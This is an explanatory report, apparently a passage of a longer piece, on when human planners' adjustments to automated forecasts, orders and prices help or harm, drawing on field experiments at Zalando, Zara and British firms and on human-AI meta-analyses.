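The managers' explanations show why the benefit was so small. They left many changes unexplained, and when they gave a reason, it was usually that demand was rising or falling. When the researchers checked this against the previous 24 weeks of sales, the managers had the direction wrong in 21% of cases for the more important parts and 24% for the others. Even when they were right, they had usually spotted a trend that the software could have detected from the same sales history.

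The company had no step for adjusting the forecast, so the managers put their opinions about demand into the stock level. At the retailer in the four-company study, forecasters put their opinions about stock into the forecast. Both companies ended up with a number that mixed a prediction with a decision, which made it hard to check either one.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five supermarkets, where managers consistently changed the automated order advice. The paper notes that managers may do this because their incentives differ from the software's aim of keeping costs down, or because they think the software is wrong. A manager who sees a cost the software leaves out could raise profit without predicting demand more accurately. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment,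 store managers also overrode the software, constantly postponing orders it recommended and rushing to place orders when it recommended none.

### Price overrides at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested decision overrides on a much bigger scale. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked its managers' price changes for some products and allowed them for others. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

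Each week the company's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimizer then chooses the discount, from 0% to 70%, that should earn the most profit within limits such as a maximum price change per week. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can then propose a bigger discount, but they can't raise a price. The overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, so the overridden products had below-average profit margins.

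The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they apply the same discount in every country. Suppose the software would discount a pair of boots by 10% in Sweden, where demand is strong, and by 40% in Spain. A manager who has heard that the style is going out of fashion enters 40% for both. The manager may be right about the trend, but Swedish customers who would have bought the boots at 10% off now get an extra 30 percentage points off.

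To limit the risk to the business, the researchers began with overrides they expected to do badly. For each one, the software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at its own price, and the researchers ranked the overrides by the difference. From the worse half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, they randomly chose groups of similar products and blocked their overrides for 15 days. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

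Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut the number of items sold by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because the products were earning little to begin with. When the researchers split the overrides in half again by predicted quality, the products in one half were losing money on average at the managers' prices. The gain from blocking was 58% smaller in the better half than in the worse half.

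The other experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. The company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Among products with an override, blocking raised prices by 14% and reduced revenue by 38%, but had no statistically significant effect on profit.

This average again combined opposite effects. Blocking the overrides that ranked in the better half reduced profit, so those managers had been making money for the company. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The two effects on profit differed by about 43 percentage points. Decision overrides therefore don't always lose money, although the 2020 car-parts experiment might suggest they do. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its managers made no difference.

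The length of the experiments may favour the software. Fashion goes out of season, and selling 65% fewer items in two weeks leaves more stock to clear later, perhaps at a bigger discount. Unless Zalando's profit figures already allowed for this, the 237% figure would have shrunk by the end of the season. The managers often cut prices because they thought the company had too much stock, and a two-week experiment would include the cost of those cuts but not all of their benefit.

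## Why planners adjust too often and what reduces the harm

At the four British companies and at Zalando, people made some changes to forecasts that helped and many that did harm. To prevent the harmful ones, a company needs to know why people make them, because a planner who misreads a sales graph needs a different remedy from one whose bonus depends on the forecast.

### Patterns in random sales

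In laboratory experiments, people often adjust statistical forecasts when they have no information that the software lacks. According to Fildes and colleagues, O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) found some evidence that people see false patterns in noise, and the resulting changes make forecasts worse. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants kept adjusting even when a display showed that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

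Random variation in sales often looks like a trend. Suppose a planner looks at the last three months of sales for 300 products, all of which vary at random around a steady level. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, one of which rises every month and one of which falls every month. By chance, about 50 products will therefore seem to be growing and another 50 declining.

People are also good at explaining such movements. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* retells an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. In December 2003, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, the price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. A planner who has such an explanation will tend to trust it over a statistical forecast, which comes without one.

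Even a planner who sees no trend may dislike the software's forecast. If a product's sales have no trend or seasonal pattern, the best forecast is the same number every month. According to *Human judgment*, people find a flat forecast odd next to a jagged sales history, so they add variation to make it look more like past sales.

These habits should produce many small adjustments, about as often up as down. They don't explain why planners raise forecasts too far.

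### Optimism

Optimism, the usual explanation for the excessive increases, only partly fits the evidence. If planners were generally optimistic, they would also cut forecasts too little when they heard bad news. Fildes and colleagues believe that their data show both. At the manufacturers, 66% of the raised forecasts turned out too high, which fits, but only 46% of the cut forecasts did. That figure should have been above 50% if planners had generally underestimated bad news. At the retailer it was 54%, but the forecasters there were often setting stock levels.

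Optimism therefore explains increases better than cuts. It should produce large increases when colleagues are enthusiastic about something, such as a promotion or a new product.

Better software doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a research summary from the German logistics university KLU, describes a study of 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Planners could change the forecasts made by machine-learning software, but their changes did not improve accuracy on average. The summary attributes this to optimism.

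### Office politics

People may also change a forecast because they want to influence what the company does with it. *Human judgment* lists seven ways this happens, taken from a 2009 article by Mello:

| Name | What people do | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Keep the forecast close to the company's financial target | Too high |
| Spinning | Change it to get a better reaction from senior managers | Usually too high |
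| Filtering | Reduce it to what the factory can supply | Too low |
| Hedging | Exaggerate demand so that operations make more stock available | Too high |
| Sandbagging | Understate demand to get an easier sales target | Too low |
| Second-guessing | Replace the forecast with a powerful manager's opinion | Either |
| Withholding | Keep relevant information from colleagues | Either |

Political adjustments can be large without containing any information about customers. Suppose the financial target for a product is 10,000 units and the system forecast is 8,500. A planner who is afraid to present a shortfall adds 1,500 only to reach the target.

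Politics doesn't always push forecasts up. In a 1994 survey of US companies by Sanders and Manrodt, 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, while a British survey found no preference either way. Fildes (1994) found that 92% of the forecasters he studied at a large multinational believed politics influenced their forecasts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' changes can make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressure them or their incentives conflict with accuracy.

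### Distrust of software that has made a mistake

Planners also adjust too often because of what Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. People tend to forgive a human expert's forecasting error but quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes a similar one. Because demand is noisy, even excellent software is wrong nearly every month, so a planner may trust it less and less even though it is more accurate than the planner.

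*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. People generally raised forecasts from a system that had been forecasting too low and cut them when it had been forecasting too high. They reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even if the two systems performed equally well. The researchers think this is because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

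Planners in the study also adjusted less as the software improved, so their distrust depended partly on how well it performed. Correcting the system may be sensible when its forecasts have been too low for a year, but a correction after one bad month is usually a reaction to noise. A large miss is also likely to prompt a large adjustment.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong.

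### The wish to show that one is working

Some of the adjustments at the four companies were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected the forecasters just wanted to leave their mark. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired, feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, and approve the rest.

This is only an anecdote, but a company could test it by shuffling the order of products each month. If the products listed first get the most changes, many of those changes have little to do with demand.

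A company can encourage planners to adjust too often by judging them on the actions they take, because leaving a good forecast alone then looks like doing nothing. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that employers often judge experts this way, and that this is one reason experts override software.

The five motives should leave different traces in a company's records:

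| Reason for adjusting | Adjustments it should produce | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing patterns in noise | Small, up or down | Laboratory experiments |
| Optimism | Large increases, especially for promotions | Forecasts too high after increases at several companies |
| Office politics | Often large, towards whatever suits the person | Surveys and one retailer |
| Distrust after an error | Against the software's recent error, larger after a large one | Laboratory experiments and one retailer |
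| Showing that one is working | Very small, on whatever comes up first | Observation and anecdote |

### Blocking small changes

Forecasting software could block meaningless small adjustments, for example by rejecting any change below 10%. This would not prevent the largest errors, which come from optimism and politics.

Fildes and colleagues tested the idea, along with several others, on roughly the last fifth of each company's data. The next table gives the mean percentage error (MAPE) for each remedy:

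| Forecasts | System forecast | Final forecast | Smaller half of adjustments cancelled | Half of wrong-direction adjustments cancelled | Every adjustment halved | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 35.0% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 52.6% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
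| Retailer, cut | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 21.7% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments made the forecasts worse in three of the four rows and hardly changed them in the other. It left the big mistakes among the increases in place and removed many useful decreases.

A gentler version is to discourage small changes rather than ban them. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, suggests software that uses an adjustment's size and direction to predict whether it is likely to help, and prompts the planner to reconsider if it isn't. Van Hove works for a company that sells supply-chain software and reports no measured effect.

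He also mentions that the food company Kraft Heinz measures the share of software forecasts that nobody changed because adjustments had added little accuracy or reduced it. This gives planners credit for leaving forecasts alone, which should discourage adjustments made to look busy. But if a company rewarded planners on this metric alone, it would also reward one who heard about the flooded bottling plant and did nothing.

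### Asking for a reason

Fildes and colleagues suggest requiring planners to choose a reason for their adjustments from a standard list, and cite a 2000 paper by Goodwin in support. They expect this to reduce the number of small, damaging adjustments. A planner who has to give a reason may decide that a 2% change isn't worth the trouble. Recording reasons would also help planners notice when two people are adjusting for the same event.

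*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports a survey in which 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for adjusting forecasts. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively, so the real figure is probably lower.

People can find a reason for almost anything, as the bond market example shows, so requiring planners to type a reason won't stop many bad adjustments if the system accepts entries like "sales are picking up". A better rule would require details that a colleague can check later, such as the customer's name, the dates and the expected effect. If planners enter "customer is stocking up" 40 times in a year and demand rises only 18 of those times, the company learns that this reason is a poor predictor of higher demand.

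The table's column for wrong-direction adjustments gives a rough idea of what better information might achieve. Cancelling half of these adjustments reduced the MAPE of the forecasts that manufacturers had raised from 42.5% to 35.0%, but reduced the MAPE of those they had lowered by only about one percentage point. The estimate is optimistic, because the researchers identified the wrong adjustments after seeing the sales. A company that asks planners for reasons would also deter some good adjustments.

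### Shrinking every adjustment

If planners tend to be right about the direction and wrong about the size, the company can keep their adjustments but make them smaller. Suppose the system forecast for a product is 400 units a month. A planner hears that a new customer is interested and raises it to 480 for four months. The next table shows how far each forecast misses:

| Month | Actual demand | No adjustment (400) | Full adjustment (480) | Half the adjustment (440) |
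|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 440 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| April | 460 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| May | 390 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| June | 430 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Average miss | | 35 | 50 | 20 |

Demand averaged 30 units above the system forecast, so the planner was right to adjust upward, but the full adjustment makes the forecast worse. Halving the adjustment gives a better forecast than either the software's or the planner's. A company that checked its forecast value added might instead tell the planner to stop adjusting.

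Halving an adjustment does harm when the planner got its size right. For example, a planner might cut a forecast from 400 units to 320 because a customer has left. If demand does fall to 320, halving the cut gives a forecast of 360, and the company has 40 units too many.

The four-company data show the same pattern. For forecasts that planners had raised, halving every adjustment reduced MAPE from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. For those they had lowered, halving increased MAPE at the retailer and at the manufacturers, where it rose from 29.8% to 49.3%.

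### Fitting the fraction to past adjustments

A company can avoid this problem by learning from its own records how much of each kind of adjustment to keep. Fildes and colleagues fitted this equation separately for raised and cut forecasts:

corrected forecast = A × system forecast + B × adjustment

If the planners' forecasts were as good as possible, A and B would both be 1. The researchers estimated them from the earlier part of the data. The next table applies their weights to a system forecast of 1,000 that someone has changed by 200:

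| Forecasts | A | B | Planner's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 0.987 | 0.450 | 1,200 | 1,077 |
| Manufacturers, cut | 0.995 | 0.989 | 800 | 797 |
| Retailer, raised | 0.864 | 0.272 | 1,200 | 918 |
| Retailer, cut | 0.913 | 0.622 | 800 | 789 |

The formula keeps less than half of a manufacturer's increase but almost all of a cut. The retailer's increases contained so little information about demand that the corrected forecast is lower than the software's original.

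This remedy was the most accurate in three of the four rows of the earlier table and tied for the best in the other. It helped most at the retailer, where it cut the MAPE for raised forecasts from 47.7% to 27.4%. The system forecast had a MAPE of 30.3%.

For the manufacturers' raised forecasts, correcting the adjustments with fitted weights gave a MAPE of 32.9%, no better than the software's 32.3% without the planners. The planners' adjustments look more useful on median error, which was 18.9% with the fitted weights, compared with 21.0% for the software and 21.7% for the uncorrected adjustments. Percentage errors also favour low forecasts, so they exaggerate the benefit of any method that shrinks increases. A single equation for all three manufacturers had a MAPE of 38.3%, so a company may need to fit its own weights.

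The bigger difficulty is that planners may change how they make adjustments once they know about the correction. A planner who learns that the software keeps only 45% of every increase can enter 444 to get an increase of about 200. Others may stop trying, because a formula will change their number anyway. The researchers tested the weights on adjustments made by planners who didn't know about any correction, so the test doesn't measure how large either effect would be.

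### Averaging the model and the manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed a simpler formula in which managers made their own forecasts and the company averaged them with the model's, giving each 50% weight. This works because managers and models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

If the model's and the manager's forecasts each have an error variance of 400 and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has an error variance of 200. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 300. If the manager copies the model, it is still 400.

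A planner who starts from the system forecast and changes it isn't making an independent forecast, so averaging the two halves the adjustment. To get the full benefit of averaging, the company would have to ask for the planner's forecast before showing the software's. This is practical for 50 important products but not for the 26,000 forecasts the retailer made each week.

Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues list several later studies in which simple averages did well. In one of them, using a 50–50 average in the periods after an adjustment had led to a big loss improved accuracy by 14%. A company could therefore average only after such losses and leave other adjustments unchanged.

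*Human judgment* recommends averaging independent forecasts from several people instead of seeking consensus in a meeting, where group pressure can distort the result.

### Choosing the model instead of changing its output

Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues tested whether people could use their judgement earlier in the process, to choose the forecasting model. Almost 700 participants, mostly students but including 90 forecasting practitioners, looked at graphs of 32 monthly data series. Some chose one of four exponential smoothing models. The others ticked boxes to say whether they saw a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the software chose the matching model. The researchers compared the results with those of a standard algorithm that favors a close fit to past data and penalizes complicated models.

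On average, the people who ticked boxes chose models about as well as the algorithm and better than those who picked from the list. Both groups chose the worst of the four models less often than the algorithm did. Both were more accurate than the algorithm on percentage errors. On an error measure scaled to a naive forecast, those who ticked boxes matched the algorithm and those who picked from the list did worse.

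Participants still saw too many patterns. Those who picked from the list chose a seasonal model 65% of the time, and those who ticked boxes chose one 57% of the time, but a seasonal model was best for only 44% of the series. The damage was limited because even a wrongly chosen model calculates its forecast from past sales.

Averaging the forecasts from the person's model and the algorithm's model worked best. The average had a lower percentage error than the algorithm alone for 99% of participants, and a lower scaled error for 90%. Averaging also made accuracy depend less on who the participant was.

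Letting people choose the forecasting model may also make them more willing to leave the forecast alone. *Human judgment* reports that users in earlier laboratory experiments were more likely to accept a software forecast if they could choose the model.

The experiment didn't compare choosing a model with adjusting its forecast, and the participants had no private information. Outside the experiment, the logistics manager at the pharmaceutical company altered the software's settings and trend lines but barely improved on an automatic forecast. Choosing a model also doesn't help a planner who knows about a flood at a competitor, because none of the models includes it.

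### Reporting the event and leaving its size to the software

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, developed a method for planners who have private information. In Human-Guided Learning, the planner tells the software only that a special event is coming. An algorithm then estimates its effect and changes the forecast.

If a planner marks a week in which a competitor will be out of stock, and sales rose by about 15% in earlier weeks marked for the same reason, the software raises the forecast by about 15%. The planner never enters a number, so the planner's enthusiasm can't inflate the adjustment. At the household products maker, planners knew when promotions were happening but overestimated their effect. With this method, the software estimates the effect instead.

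In a related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, the planner also estimates how strong the effect will be, and the algorithm learns how much weight to give the estimate. If a planner's predicted increases of 60% have usually turned out to be 30%, the algorithm learns to halve the planner's next estimate.

Brau and her co-authors compared these methods with four older ones in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than ordinary adjustment, statistical correction of people's forecasts, averaging, and using people's judgement as an input to a model. It did about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning and sometimes better. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, a summary from Aloysius's business school, says the field study covered more than three million events at a partner company. The summary is slightly more cautious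 about Human-Guided Learning, describing it as often among the most accurate methods but not always the best.

Both methods need data on earlier events. If no competitor has ever had a flood, the algorithm cannot estimate the effect of one, and the planner has to guess. A salesperson can still mark an event that is unlikely to happen.

### Showing managers what a change costs

People might stop making harmful changes if they could see the effect, although Lim and O'Connor's participants did not stop. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied a real attempt to show people this effect at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommends clearance prices and each country's manager decides whether to follow them. These managers override recommended prices rather than adjust forecasts.

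In a 2008 trial at Zara, pricing software raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations and kept to their old rule of thumb of watching how quickly stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week the stock was expected to last was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that the manager would override the recommended price, and with overrides that were 10.8% larger.

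Zara first changed the software so that managers could see the revenue it was designed to maximize. This had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. Zara then added a reference point for comparing that revenue. After both changes, managers of franchised shops followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

A manager who learns that their own price should bring in €71,000 can't tell whether that is good. If the software also shows that the recommended price should bring in €80,000, the manager can see that the override would cost €9,000. Even so, the franchise managers went on overriding more than 40% of the recommendations.

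### The case against tight limits

Any rule that stops or shrinks adjustments will also affect the rare adjustment that prevents a large error. Suppose the system forecasts demand of 100 units, and a planner cuts the forecast to 30 because a big customer has cancelled its contract. If demand is 20, the planner's forecast is off by 10 units. A rule that halves every adjustment would make the forecast 65, which is off by 45.

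This appears to have happened in the four-company data. Halving the manufacturers' cuts to the system forecasts lowered the median error slightly, from 18.3% to 16.9%, mostly because of one company. Judged by the median alone, the rule would have seemed to work. But the mean error rose by almost 20 points, because some of the cuts had been correcting extreme errors in those forecasts.

Limits on adjustments could also reduce profit. In the field experiment reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting merchants change the software's forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average, and a strict limit might have given up part of that gain. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers can improve forecasts when there is little past data or the market is very uncertain, and a company-wide limit would restrict those adjustments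 too.

A minimum size for adjustments may also lead planners to make larger ones. If the software rejects changes below 10%, someone who wants to add 5% can enter 10%, doubling an adjustment that may have had no basis. People are also less averse to an algorithm if they can make small changes to its output, according to research by Dietvorst and his co-authors that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite.

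These objections apply most strongly to rules that treat every adjustment alike. The fitted weights barely changed the manufacturers' cuts, so the planner who cut the forecast from 100 to 30 would have kept nearly all of the change. A company could also exempt any adjustment that the planner attributes to a specific event. Some planners would invent events to get around the limit, but the company could check afterwards whether the events had happened.

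## Choosing which automated decisions a person should review

Limits on adjustments apply only after a planner has looked at a forecast. A company can also decide which forecasts, orders or prices a planner sees at all, and leave the rest to the software. Whether a review pays depends on three amounts:

value of review = gain where the reviewer knows something − damage where they do not − cost of their time

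Suppose a distributor's software places 10,000 orders a month. For 500 of them, the planner knows something the software doesn't, and changing the order adds an average of $60 in profit. The planner has no extra information about the other 9,500 but changes some of them anyway, which loses an average of $2 for each one reviewed. Reviewing any order takes three minutes and costs another $2. The distributor could have the planner review every order, or use a rule that flags 1,000 for review, including 300 of the 500 the planner knows more about.

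| Orders the planner reviews | Number reviewed | Planner knows something | Gain | Damage | Time | Net value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | $30,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | −$9,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | $18,000 | $1,400 | $2,000 | +$14,600 |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 50 | $3,000 | $1,900 | $2,000 | −$900 |
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Reviewing every order loses money, although the planner's information is worth $30,000. The flagging rule misses 200 useful cases but still does far better, because the planner doesn't have to review 8,800 orders they know nothing about. The random sample shows that reviewing fewer orders isn't enough by itself.

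A more skilled planner might gain $75 on each order they know about and lose only $1 on each of the others. Reviewing every order would then be worth $8,000 a month, and reviewing only the flagged orders would be worth $19,800. The ordinary planner gains more than $8,000 a month from the flagged orders, so choosing the orders well would help that planner more than becoming an expert.

The same numbers give a break-even point for a single order. If p is the chance that the planner knows something useful about it, a review pays when:

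p > (damage + time) ÷ (gain + damage) = (2 + 2) ÷ (60 + 2) = 6.5%

The chance is 5% across all orders, 30% among flagged orders and about 2% among the rest. If the planner's information were worth $200 an order instead of $60, the break-even point would fall to just under 2%, and the distributor should review every order.

### What a flagging rule needs

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues tested this idea on medical images in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). Doctors examine photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and the software's was about 4% when it read every image. When the software read some images and doctors read the others, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

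The software was better on average but not on every image. It made no errors on roughly 40% of them and far more errors than usual on a small group. Giving it the easy images also freed the doctors' time, so several could look at each hard image.

Raghu and colleagues estimated the doctors' error and the software's error on each image, and gave the software the images where its advantage was greatest. Both estimates matter. Suppose the software's expected error is 40% on a product whose sales are mostly noise. A rule based only on the software's error would flag that product for review every month, although the planner can't predict noise either.

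Many rules for choosing which decisions a person reviews use only the software's confidence. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes one with two thresholds. When software checks whether two customer records belong to the same person, it might accept matches it rates above 95%, reject those below 5%, and send the rest to a reviewer. Moving the thresholds apart improves accuracy but sends the reviewer more cases.

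The software's confidence in a forecast is a poor guide to whether people know something it doesn't. Its estimated error for juice sales may be very small in the month when a rival's bottling plant floods, because its sales history contains no sign of the flood. A rule for flagging demand forecasts therefore needs both estimates of error and a way for salespeople and planners to report events. It should also give priority to products where errors are expensive, since a small share of SKUs at the car-parts chain produced nearly all the profit from adjustments.

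A company can use its own records to estimate both errors only for the products its planners already adjust. To find out what its rule misses, the distributor could ask the planner to review 200 randomly chosen unflagged orders a month and record their changes without applying them. This would cost $400 in time and find only four or five useful cases a month, so the distributor would need many months of samples to judge the rule.

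### People and software on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The 370 results span many tasks, so the paper converts each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

On average, people who used AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

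The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, combining them beat either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Combinations also lost 0.27 on tasks where participants chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where participants created something, such as text or images, although that gain could be due to chance.

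Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments on two tasks, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

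The same three researchers published a newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in October 2026. It covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction:

| Comparison | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
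| Number of results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In the 2026 synthesis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not establish that the division caused the better results. They checked the agents' work themselves on only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may contain undetected errors.

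The comparison with the better of the two is slightly biased against combinations. Researchers identify the better one after seeing each experiment's results, which may partly reflect luck, while a company has to choose beforehand. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

The results also fit the earlier point that planners improve forecasts less as the software gets better. Planners who beat a badly tuned exponential smoothing formula are like the bird experts, who were more accurate than the software. The same planners may be less accurate than a strong machine-learning model, as the people reading hotel reviews were.

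### From forecasts to other decisions

Companies and governments also ask people to review automated decisions about loans, payments, medical images and prison sentences. Findings from forecasting apply to these decisions only if the reviewer has information the system lacks, can tell when it matters, learns from the results, and can undo mistakes.

Reviewers often have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI system's predictions. The history, which the AI lacked, improved their assessments. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations. But the review also reports longer sentences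 for Black convicts, which suggests that some departures from an algorithm come from bias.

Using this information well is harder. The AI in the radiology experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated each prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Planners make this second mistake when they adjust a forecast for something it already includes.

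Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases the AI should decide alone and which should involve a radiologist, counting a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the lung, they found that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

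Copying this for demand forecasts may be a mistake. A radiologist can produce a complete diagnosis from an X-ray, but a planner who hears about a flood knows only one thing about next month's sales. If the planner had to forecast without the software, the company would lose the information in the sales history about everything else.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were experienced and had other information about the family. A miscalculated score may also be easier to notice than a properly calculated forecast that misses one event.

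Feedback should help reviewers learn when their judgment is better than the system's. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included feedback on the right answer. Human–AI combinations scored 0.17 below the better of the human or the AI alone in studies without feedback, and 0.12 above it in studies with feedback. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

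None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between them could explain the result. The result is worth testing in such an experiment, but it is a weak reason to expect feedback to fix a failing review process. Lim and O'Connor's participants made harmful adjustments even when they received feedback.

Forecasters get quick feedback because sales figures arrive every month, but many other reviewers don't. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) discusses the same problem in fraud detection, where results arrive late and past decisions affect which results anyone sees. It proposes checking a random sample of cases, automating a group of decisions only when the checks support it, and leaving the rest to analysts.

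The last condition is that people can undo mistakes. A distributor that orders too much juice in May can order less in June, but a patient with a missed tumour may not get another chance. Higher stakes don't necessarily call for more review, because they increase both the gain from review and the damage a reviewer can do. If both amounts in the distributor's example were ten times larger, the break-even chance would fall only from 6.5% to 3.5%, because the planner's time would matter less. Reviewing the flagged orders would then earn $164,000 a month, compared with $90,000 for reviewing everything.

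The case for reviewing every decision is stronger when a wrong approval can't be reversed but a wrong refusal can. For example, delaying a genuine large payment by a day does little harm. The evidence on this condition is thin, and the 2024 meta-analysis did not test reversibility.

### Reasons for review that averages miss

These experiments all measure average performance, but many companies keep a person in the process for other reasons. The person might catch a rare disaster, answer for the decision, or stay practised enough to take over if the software fails. A company that removed reviewers because average performance looked better without them could lose these benefits and not notice for years.

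Experiments are too small to reveal much about rare disasters. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis gave each participant about 30 cases, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases would almost never come up.

Such failures can change the distributor's calculation. Suppose that once every two years, the software orders a hundred times too much of a product, costing the company $500,000. A planner who reviews every order and catches half of these errors saves about $10,400 a month on average, which turns the loss of $9,000 into a gain of $1,400. That is still much less than the $14,600 from the flagged orders. A rule that stops any order far above its usual size would also catch this error, and the planner wouldn't have to read the other 9,999 orders.

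The remaining argument for reviewing everything is that a serious error can look ordinary, but a tired reviewer is least likely to notice that kind of error. The evidence on whether people catch the software's errors is mixed. The hotline study suggests they sometimes do, and *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites another study in which analysts overrode an AI more often when it had made a mistake. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people typically defer to automated tools, and that explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. A company could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the planner's queue and counting how many the planner stops.

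Accountability is partly a legal matter. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is between that person working with AI and without it. The human-AI combinations in both meta-analyses did well on that comparison.

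Where the law leaves a choice, having someone sign off on each decision may provide less accountability than it seems to. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines three things policymakers expect of a human overseer: the right to override the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all relevant information. It argues that each is either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to achieve. A planner with 10,000 orders to approve would take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. It would be fairer to make a named manager responsible for the flagging rule and its results, because the manager can change the rule.

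The argument about skill has the least evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Planners who never make a forecast plausibly get worse at it, and a company would find out when it most needed their skill, after a shock like the 2020 pandemic had made the software's forecasts useless.

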